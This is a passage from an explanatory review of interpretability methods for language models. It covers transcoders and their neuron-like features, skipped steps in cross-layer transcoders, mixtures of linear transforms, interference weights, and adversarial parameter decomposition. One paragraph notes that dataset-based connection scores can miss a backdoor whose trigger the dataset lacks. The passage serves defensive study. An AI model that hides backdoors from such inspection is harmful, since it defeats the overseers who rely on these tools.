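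The 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition allow a test with larger changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a transcoder with 131,072 features and selected those that write to the same directions as the addition neurons. There were 87, of which 63 closely matched one of the neurons. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the original layer's output:

| removed | accuracy on addition |
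|---|---|
| **nothing** | 94.3% |
| **the 63 features that match neurons** | 75.2% |
| **all 87 features** | 30.6% |
| **the 28 neurons themselves** | 23.6% |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points. Perhaps the model needs at least one of the two groups to add. Either way, the neuron features account for only part of the fall to 30.6%.

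The results of a test on line breaks were also mixed. Some features help a model track the number of characters already on a line, and each is most active at a particular position in the line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest such features followed the activity of a single neuron. A looser search across all layers found 142 features with a peak, of which 27 were neuron features.

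### Features that combine neurons

As the bigram test showed, transcoders can also find concepts that have no neuron of their own, though how many they find depends on how they are trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder matched 2.6% of the bigrams, while one trained to work well at several sizes at once matched 21.7%.

Another case comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three neurons respond to the Russian word, and none of them stands for red alone. One also responds to words such as "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". One transcoder had features that were active only on "red". The decoder of one of them is roughly

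0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (a third neuron) + 0.09 × (a fourth)

where each bracket stands for that neuron's writing vector. This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the red-or-transparent neuron alone. The combination makes sense, because red is the concept that the two main neurons share. However, another transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features for this prompt, and one of them kept the mixture of "red" and "transparent".

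Some evidence also suggests that such combinations are common. When a feature was active in one of the transcoders for layer 22, the neuron with the most similar reading direction was among the layer's 128 strongest neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Many features that aren't copies of neurons may therefore pick out part of what a neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these narrower concepts, and the Jacobian results give little reason to think it computes with them.

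### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the model, because its features can write to the outputs of later layers without going through those layers' own features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) examines this with a hand-built network whose computation takes two steps. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and has to detect when both a ≠ b and c ≠ d.

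The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The separate transcoders recovered the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer, and its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs on which the answer is yes. For example, the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. This feature can write e and g to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second's.

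The difference appears when a researcher intervenes between the layers. Suppose a and c are 1, b and d are −1, and the researcher sets e to 0 after the first layer. In the original network, the second layer computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the answer changes to no. In the cross-layer transcoder, the feature has already written the second layer's answer, so the answer remains yes.

The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it depends on a feature's activation times the length of its decoder vectors joined into one. A feature with activation 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4. In transcoders that only limit the number of active features, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

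Real models show the expected pattern. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from cross-layer features in the first two layers, but with separate transcoders the contribution built up steadily with depth. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders, where the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to neurons.

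Different transcoders can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Lange and colleagues found features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produce "sell". Suppressing the verb features changed the output to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

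Nobody knows the true mechanism here, and Lange and colleagues grant that the cross-layer transcoder could be right. But the verb features also work on text other than the MIT licence, which is good evidence that the model uses something like them. One reader objected that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested giving the small network inputs other than 1 and −1. Another had already tried penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, a remedy that Lange and colleagues propose. In transcoders for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

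Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which might use a different mechanism from the MLPs they replace. To test for this, they pushed the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. This supports the connections a graph shows, but pushing on known features can easily miss a step for which the transcoder has no feature.

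### Mixtures of linear transforms

Some of the trouble may come from building an MLP's output out of single vectors. Suppose a layer rotates part of its input by 90 degrees whenever the text is in Spanish. One matrix describes this completely, but a transcoder has to approximate it with separate features for different input directions. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore replace the features with matrices that switch on and off:

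f(x) = φ(e₁ · x − b₁) U₁V₁x + φ(e₂ · x − b₂) U₂V₂x + …

Here φ is a nonlinearity that makes most of the terms 0 on any one token. The vector eᵢ determines when a transform is active, and the matrix UᵢVᵢ determines what it does to the residual stream. To save parameters, Vᵢ reduces x to between 32 and 512 numbers, which Uᵢ then expands. In the Spanish example, e₁ would detect Spanish and U₁V₁ would be the rotation. If the stream had two coordinates, U₁V₁ would have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It would rotate every input by 90 degrees, so (2, 1) would become (−1, 2).

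This gives an MLP layer the form of an attention layer, with each transform corresponding to an OV circuit. A researcher can use the weights alone to compute how strongly a transform connects an earlier feature to a later one.

Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the same number of active units, the mixtures reconstructed the MLP's output much better than the transcoders did. Even the smallest mixtures did better than transcoders that used 1,024 times as much computing power. On an 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians also agreed substantially better with the MLP's than the transcoders' Jacobians did, and the transcoders' agreement got worse as the transcoders grew larger.

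But the comparison counts active units, and a transform that handles 512 numbers at once does far more than a feature that writes one vector. The better match is therefore partly to be expected, and larger units are also harder to read. The team could often tell when a transform was active, for example on full stops or in Spanish text, but what the transform did was less clear. Directly computed connections between features were hard to interpret, and in one graph a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform that was also about France. The team had more success with graphs for particular prompts, though many connections in them passed through transforms for common words such as "is".

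### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method independently. Their Mixture of Decoders computes a list of neurons z, about as long as the original MLP's, and passes it through a few of many output matrices, which they call experts:

MxD(x) = a₁W₁z + a₂W₂z + …

The numbers a₁, a₂, … depend on x, and all but a few, such as 32, are 0 on each token. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate output matrices would need about 51 billion parameters. So all the experts share one matrix D, and each has only its own vector cᵢ, which rescales the coordinates of the output:

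Wᵢz = cᵢ ⊙ Dz

For example, if Dz is (2, 3) and cᵢ is (1, −1), the expert writes (2, −3). This factorization reduces the number of parameters from 51 billion to about 19 million. If cᵢ has no zeros, Wᵢ has the same rank as D, so each expert can write in as many independent directions as D can, while a transcoder feature can write in only one.

The team trained 108 substitute layers of several kinds for four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the mixtures increased the models' prediction loss less than transcoders or the skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues did. The mixtures' reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. Single experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering the model's text.

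The accuracy makes these mixtures attractive as replacements for MLP layers, and Oldfield and colleagues consider it some evidence of faithfulness. But Olah's example shows that matching outputs is not enough to establish it. Each expert also keeps thousands of neurons with their nonlinearities, so knowing which experts are active doesn't give a fixed matrix from the layer's input to its output. The experts differ only in how they rescale the residual stream's coordinates, which have no meaning of their own. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their smaller transforms have more specific and readable functions, but they have not compared the two methods.

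## Why can weights between interpretable features still mislead?

A researcher can compute the virtual weight between any two transcoder features and get a wiring diagram that covers every input. Much of this diagram would be noise even if the transcoder had found exactly the right features for every MLP layer, because features in superposition overlap, which gives unrelated features nonzero connections.

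### Three features in two dimensions

Imagine a residual stream with two coordinates that has to carry three properties: whether a text is French, a recipe or a contract. An early layer has one feature for each property, and these features write unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer has three features that detect the same properties, each reading with the vector that its counterpart writes. The dot products are the virtual weights:

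| | from French | from recipe | from contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to French** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **to recipe** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **to contract** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The later layer needs only the 1s. The other six weights are −0.5 only because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but a researcher might conclude from them that the model treats French as evidence against recipes. These weights often do no harm. If a text is French and nothing else, the later recipe feature receives −0.5, and its ReLU turns that into 0. But on a French recipe, the later French and recipe features each receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what they should.

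Choosing other vectors could change where the errors appear but not eliminate them, because a 3×3 table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has rank 3, while a product of matrices that goes through two coordinates has rank at most 2.

Real models are much more crowded. A transcoder for GPT-2 small may have 24,576 features that write to a stream of 768 coordinates, so two such layers have about 604 million virtual weights between them. If all the vectors had length 1 and random directions, a typical weight would have a magnitude of about 0.04, and the largest into any one feature would be about 0.15. More than a hundred accidental weights into a feature would be larger than a real connection of 0.1.

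### Real weights and interference

Olah and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference weights. In a note they describe as very preliminary, they study these weights in toy networks where the correct connections are known. One network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so only 100 of the 10,000 weights between features are wanted. When the team trained two such networks from different random starts, the wanted weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

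In that network, one could find the real weights by looking for large ones. This fails in a second network, which is trained to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features compressed into 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 entries of A are nonzero, and their sizes vary. Many interference weights in the trained network are as large as real ones.

The note defines interference in two ways. One is based on how each weight compares with the value it would have if the model didn't have to compress its features. The other is based on whether removing the weight makes the model's loss worse. Both take too much computation for a large model, because a transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs of features to check.

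Olah and colleagues think that ignoring interference weights altogether is probably roughly right for questions about alignment, but they aren't fully convinced it is safe. The weights are still part of the model, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples.

### Weighting connections by activity

A cheaper remedy is to check which features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues take the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j and multiply it by a statistic of their activations, aᵢ and aⱼ, over many texts. Expected residual attribution (ERA) uses the average of aᵢ, counting it as 0 wherever feature j is off:

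ERA = V × average of (aᵢ if aⱼ > 0, otherwise 0)

Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so the target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which j is strongly active:

TWERA = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

For example, suppose feature j has the values 3, 0, 1 and 0 on four tokens. Feature X is active only on the first token, with value 2, and its weight to j is 1. Feature Y is active only on the second token, with value 4, and its weight to j is 5. Y has the larger weight, but it is never active when j is, so its ERA and TWERA are both 0. For X, ERA is 1 × 2/4 = 0.5 and TWERA is 1 × 1.5/1 = 1.5.

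Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games, and sorting by TWERA brought more sensible connections to the top. They also examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since more text might have activated both at once.

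TWERA filters out noise, but it also gives high scores to many connections with tiny virtual weights. It handles inhibition badly, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their connection scores 0.

A more basic problem, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out, is that both scores depend on a dataset. Like activation methods, they can therefore miss connections that the dataset doesn't activate. For example, if the dataset doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, a connection that only the trigger activates scores 0, just like an interference weight. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead keep connections whose virtual weights are unusually large. This can let large interference weights through, which is one reason WeightLens also has to run the model.

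Ameisen and colleagues had more success with raw weights when they limited the features to one subject. They kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections among these made sense. But this method also uses data to choose the features.

### A tiny model with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained language model small enough for measurements that take a lot of computation. The model has 2.9 million parameters and was trained on English text and code. It has a single layer with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 256 coordinates, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so every path between two nonlinearities is a fixed product of matrices.

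A transcoder with 4,096 features replaced the MLP, and multiplying the weight matrices gave all the connections among tokens, positions, features and logits. An input is one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text, and the embedding matrix W_E has a column for each token and each position.

| connection | product | virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| **input to logit** | W_U W_E | 21.0 million |
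| **input to feature** | W_enc W_E | 21.0 million |
| **feature to logit** | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| **input to logit, through a head** | W_U W_OV W_E | 83.9 million |
| **input to feature, through a head** | W_enc W_OV W_E | 83.9 million |
| **input to input, as an attention score** | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 104.9 million |

Together with the transcoder's error, these roughly 331 million weights reproduce the model's output exactly. But training could not set each weight independently. For example, the 16.8 million weights that connect tokens directly to logits are all computed from the 2.1 million numbers in the token embedding and the unembedding.

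The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction during training, it makes the prediction worse. The direct path, the attention heads and the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but the model still gets the word right because "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

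### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's effect on every logit, and Var_p is the variance of those effects when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. If a weight w affects a single logit, and the model gives that token the probability p, this becomes

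½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection. With s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.026, about 130 times as much. So a large weight can be ineffective if the token it promotes is never plausible.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it. The loss, in nats, is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct token. Suppose a weight adds 1 to a token's logit and the model gives that token a probability of 50%. Without the weight, the probability would be 27%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 when it isn't, so the weight helps on average only if the token is correct more than 38% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt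 on others, so measuring a weight's average helpfulness takes a lot of text. The team used a billion tokens for a random sample of weights.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights from "IN" are sorted by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible capital-letter continuations.

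Some large weights are helpful, and others are interference. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and to tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but other harmful weights stay near the top.

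A weight can also mislead because another path cancels it. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in code, but its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. A set of negative weights matters more. Spaces and line breaks receive similar input through attention, and these weights keep the feature off on spaces. ERA would tend to miss such weights. Effectiveness detects them because, for connections into features, Turner and colleagues calculate it by recomputing the feature's value without the weight.

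### How many weights can one remove?

The most effective weights are almost all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same kind. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones are mixed.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text:

| share removed | weights left | rise in loss |
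|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing all tokens with equal probability would give 8.32, so even in the last row the loss rises by only about 1% of that difference. Removing the smallest weights instead did much worse at every level. But 50 million weights is still 17 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters, and cutting the number down to 2.9 million severely damaged the predictions.

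A better score might make it possible to remove more weights, so the team estimated how many are worth keeping. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. This figure alone isn't informative, because measurement noise would make about half of all useless weights look helpful. But when the team counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent still remained, which is tens of millions of weights for a one-layer model.

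Many of these weights help very little. In the sample, the most helpful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. About 8 million weights would be enough to keep 90% of the benefit, provided that removing many weights together has the same effect as removing them one at a time.

### Better filters or better units

Turner and colleagues conclude that the choice of units now limits progress more than the score used to filter the weights. Helpfulness, the most direct measure of a weight's value, would keep about as many weights as effectiveness does, so they suspect that no other score would do much better. They also suspect that the same model might need far fewer connections if it were described using different units.

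For example, suppose the model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. With tokens as units, this rule takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes only 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units, and 1,000 out of the second. Filtering can't produce this shorter description, because it only removes weights and can't create new units. The team hasn't yet found better units, so the conclusion remains a suspicion.

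*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) reports a similar problem with a different method, which learns which virtual weights to switch off while training the transcoders and can keep inhibitory connections. In a six-layer model, many connections made sense, but one feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature could have replaced most of them. The results are preliminary, and many of the features never became active.

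Some evidence also suggests that filters can improve. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model with 128 features and trained a score for every virtual weight. At each training step they picked a random number k, mostly kept the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusted the scores to lower the loss. The learned scores identified the real weights far better than ERA, TWERA or the size of the weights. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights gave a lower loss than the full network. But the correct units of the toy model are known in advance, so this doesn't show that a better filter would be enough for a language model.

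Learned scores do have one advantage over helpfulness in that they consider many weights at once. If two weights cancel, as the position inputs to the line-break feature nearly do, removing either one may raise the loss, so both count as helpful even though removing both might not raise it. The share of weights that count as helpful when tested one at a time may overstate how many the model needs.

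### Interference in attention

Attention has the same problem. About 82% of the virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model belong to the QK and OV connections of its four heads, and the QK weights they examined include the same mixture of helpful, harmful and ineffective connections. The weight from "IN" to "utions" runs straight from a token to a logit, bypassing both attention and the MLP.

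The bottleneck inside a head is even narrower than the residual stream. In this model, each head's QK table has 5,120 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64 because the queries and keys have only 64 entries. Kamath and colleagues trace attention scores to pairs of features one prompt at a time, which leaves out features that aren't active on that prompt. Anyone who listed the weights for all prompts would have to deal with interference in attention heads too.

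Interference therefore can't by itself explain why MLP layers are harder to read than attention, but it is harder to diagnose in an MLP. Both ends of the "utions" weight are words, so there is no doubt about what it connects. But when a weight to or from a transcoder feature makes no sense, the weight may be interference, or the transcoder may have learned the wrong feature.

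## What does splitting the weights themselves recover?

A transcoder can learn the wrong features because it is a separate network that only has to imitate the MLP layer. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals. It looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any one token. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole small language model. People can often name what the pieces respond to, in attention layers as well as MLP layers. But VPD splits the matrices on either side of an MLP's nonlinearity separately and leaves the nonlinearity in place between them.

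### Matrices as sums of pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece has an input vector, v, and an output vector, u. For an input x, the first piece multiplies u₁ by v₁ · x and adds the result to the output. Δ is the part of the weights that the pieces don't include, and training keeps it small.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, including singular value decomposition. VPD allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate features in superposition. It chooses the split by finding which pieces the model can do without on each token.

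For this it trains a second network, which gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on every token. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the piece there. An importance of 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or partly, shouldn't change the model's predictions. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece always stays. If g is 0, it can shrink to any size or vanish. If g is 0.3, it keeps at least 30% of its size.

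VPD sets r in two ways. It draws random values, and it also runs an optimiser, the adversary, that searches for the values that change the model's predictions most. The training loss has five terms:

| term | what it penalises | weight |
|---|---|---|
| **random removal** | KL divergence from the original model when r is random | 0.5 |
| **adversarial removal** | the same when the adversary sets r | 0.5 |
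| **importance** | gᵖ, summed over the pieces | 0.0002 |
| **frequency** | gᵖ times log₂(1 + the piece's total gᵖ over the batch) | 0.0001 |
| **remainder** | the average squared entry of Δ | 10 million |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 therefore contributes 0.25 to the third term at first and 0.76 at the end, so the term gradually becomes more like a count of the pieces in use.

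The frequency term separates mechanisms that could fit into one piece. For example, if two unrelated mechanisms write the same vector u, their sum u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ equals u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is a single piece. Suppose the model needs each mechanism on 50 tokens, never both at once. The importance term then totals 100 whether the mechanisms are merged or separate, but the frequency term totals 100 × log₂ 101 (about 666) for the merged piece and 2 × 50 × log₂ 51 (about 567) for two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

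VPD builds on two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) introduced splitting a network's parameters into parts that the network uses only occasionally, but storing each part took as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these parts with pieces of single matrices, and added the learned importances and random removal. Both studies worked mainly with toy models. Other researchers then used SPD to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to split a single layer of GPT-2 small, but didn't check what the worst possible removal would do. VPD added the adversary and the frequency term. Without the adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues could find removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that left the model's predictions worse than random.

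### Why any combination of pieces must be removable

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking that the predictions stay the same is too weak a test. For example, suppose a matrix copies two inputs to two outputs. The natural split has a piece P that copies the first input and a piece Q that copies the second. Add a piece C that reads the average of the two inputs and writes it to both outputs. C alone turns (1, 1) into (1, 1), as the original matrix does. To keep the total equal to the original matrix, Δ has to be −C.

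On the input (1, 1), training could mark only C as important, which costs less than marking both P and Q. The outputs with C in place are:

| P and Q | Δ | output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | 1, 1 |
| kept | kept | 1, 1 |
| kept | removed | 2, 2 |
| removed | kept | 0, 0 |

Removing everything except C gives the right answer, but other removals don't. With random values of r, the output is right on average, but each coordinate is typically off by about 0.4. The adversary finds the last two rows, where the error is 1. The natural split doesn't have this problem. On (1, 1) the output depends on both P and Q, and on (1, 0) Q reads 0, so removing Q doesn't change the output.

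C is the same shortcut as the extra feature for (1, 1) in the unfaithful transcoder example. In the extreme case, a decomposition could have one piece for every training text, with weights chosen to give the model's predictions for that text. Keeping only that piece would then reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the pieces would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Requiring that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination rules this out, because the pieces for other texts would interfere whenever they were left in.

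The requirement should also let researchers combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the model. For this to work, if one set of pieces accounts for the model's behaviour on one text and a second set accounts for its behaviour on another, a model with both sets must still behave correctly on both texts.

### Six pieces or 150

An experiment on the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the choice of test matters. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and trained new importances to preserve only this prediction. In a test that completely removed all the other pieces, six were enough. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

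The six pieces can produce "her", but they aren't a complete explanation because they can't counteract the parts of the model that push towards other words. When the adversary chose which of the other pieces to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Training the importances against the adversary gave 150 pieces, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443. Nobody has worked out what all 150 do.

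A second prompt also supports the stricter test, adversarial removal. The model predicts ">" after "<u,v" with a probability of 0.547, which falls to 0.015 without the relevant output pieces of the second attention layer. When the team removed those pieces from their explanation, along with everything outside it, the explanation still gave ">" a probability of about 1. Under adversarial removal it gave 0.021, close to the model's 0.015.

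Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much circuit research has this problem, since it usually tests a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way. The circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B passed tests that set the other neurons to their average values. It might need to be larger to pass if an adversary chose how to remove the rest.

### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

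The decomposed model has four layers, a residual stream of 768 coordinates and 3,072 GELU neurons per layer. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are in the 24 attention and MLP matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues split. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. On an average token, 205 pieces had an importance above 0. Each piece holds at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 pieces hold fewer than 800,000, which is less than 3% of the numbers in the matrices.

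The team measured the model's prediction loss with different pieces in place and Δ left out. They also looked up how far the original model had got in its training when it had the same loss:

| pieces in place | loss | share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| **original model** | 2.71 | 100% |
| **all pieces** | 2.72 | 82% |
| **unimportant pieces shrunk at random** | 2.84 | 27% |
| **importance above 0** | 2.94 | 12% |
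| **importance above 0.1** | 2.95 | 11% |
| **every piece multiplied by its importance** | 2.99 | 9% |
| **importance above 0.5** | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together reproduce the model almost exactly. With only the pieces that VPD marks as important on each token, the loss is noticeably worse at 2.94, which matches a model that has had 12% of the training. That is still a good result for a method that replaces every attention and MLP matrix at once, but an explanation based only on the important pieces leaves out some of what the model learned.

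To test whether the pieces have recognisable meanings, the team showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, the model did about as well with the pieces as with transcoder features.

The method takes a lot of computation. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that the network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. It processed 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model's own training. Multiplying parameters by tokens suggests that training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model.

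### More room without more pieces

Larger transcoders tend to split general features into narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD does this too by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. The number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972), and the accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features at every size.

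The team also compared the writing vectors in small and large decompositions. In a transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. For VPD's smallest and largest decompositions, the figure was 2.7%. The VPD result is weaker evidence than it looks, because pieces from different VPD runs don't resemble one another much anyway.

That also showed up when the team repeated the same decomposition from different random starts. They paired each piece or feature with its most similar counterpart in another run and averaged the cosines:

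| method | average best cosine |
|---|---|
| **VPD, writing vectors** | 0.48 |
| **VPD, reading vectors** | 0.52 |
| **VPD, whole pieces** | 0.28 |
| **ordinary transcoder** | 0.81 |
| **transcoder trained on the model's predictions** | 0.44 |

VPD is far less consistent between runs than an ordinary transcoder, and roughly level with a transcoder that, like VPD, trains on the model's final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may not have one correct set of mechanisms, and that several splits could be equally faithful. If so, a researcher who finds a piece for some behaviour can't assume that another run would find the same one.

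### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the prediction loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active units. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or the total number of parameters in use.

But VPD trains on the model's predictions, while transcoders usually train to match each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the predictions as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. VPD had trained on about 26 times as much text.

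These better scores held only under the conditions in which each transcoder had trained. Some transcoders had trained only on the original model's residual stream. When their input also contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the increase in loss grew from as little as 0.18 to around 3. Transcoders that had trained with those errors did badly without them. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which an MLP layer doesn't do. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. The comparison therefore doesn't favor VPD on accuracy, though it is some reason to trust VPD's account of the mechanism more.

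### How much robustness is enough?

The adversary can still break the decomposition if it searches for long enough. These are the KL divergences from the original model when the adversary controls only what VPD has marked as unimportant:

| steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the matrices to zero gives about 67, so after 320 steps, removing "unimportant" pieces does more than half as much damage as removing everything.

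Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. Models in superposition contain many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise. Suppose there are 100, and each adds 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the negative ones raises it to about 0.5, even though the model wasn't really using any of them. To withstand this, a decomposition would have to include them all as important, which would make its explanations uselessly long.

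They suggest instead that a decomposition is robust enough if the removals someone might actually make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, are unlikely to cause problems on the inputs that matter. They admit they don't know how much robustness this takes, or whether their decomposition has it.

The argument about noise explains why some failures are acceptable, but it probably doesn't excuse a collapse this large. In this test, the adversary had to give each piece a single value of r across all 65,536 tokens of a batch. The team imposed this restriction so that the adversary would look for systematic flaws rather than exploit the noise on individual texts. They also think that training with a better adversary could achieve much higher robustness.

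### Editing one piece

The earlier emoticon edit is a direct test of whether the pieces are useful. The edited piece was one of six in the third layer's W_out that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its writing vector u with

−α u_o / |u_o|

where u_o is the direction that raises the logit of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because the piece's reading, v · x, is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel.

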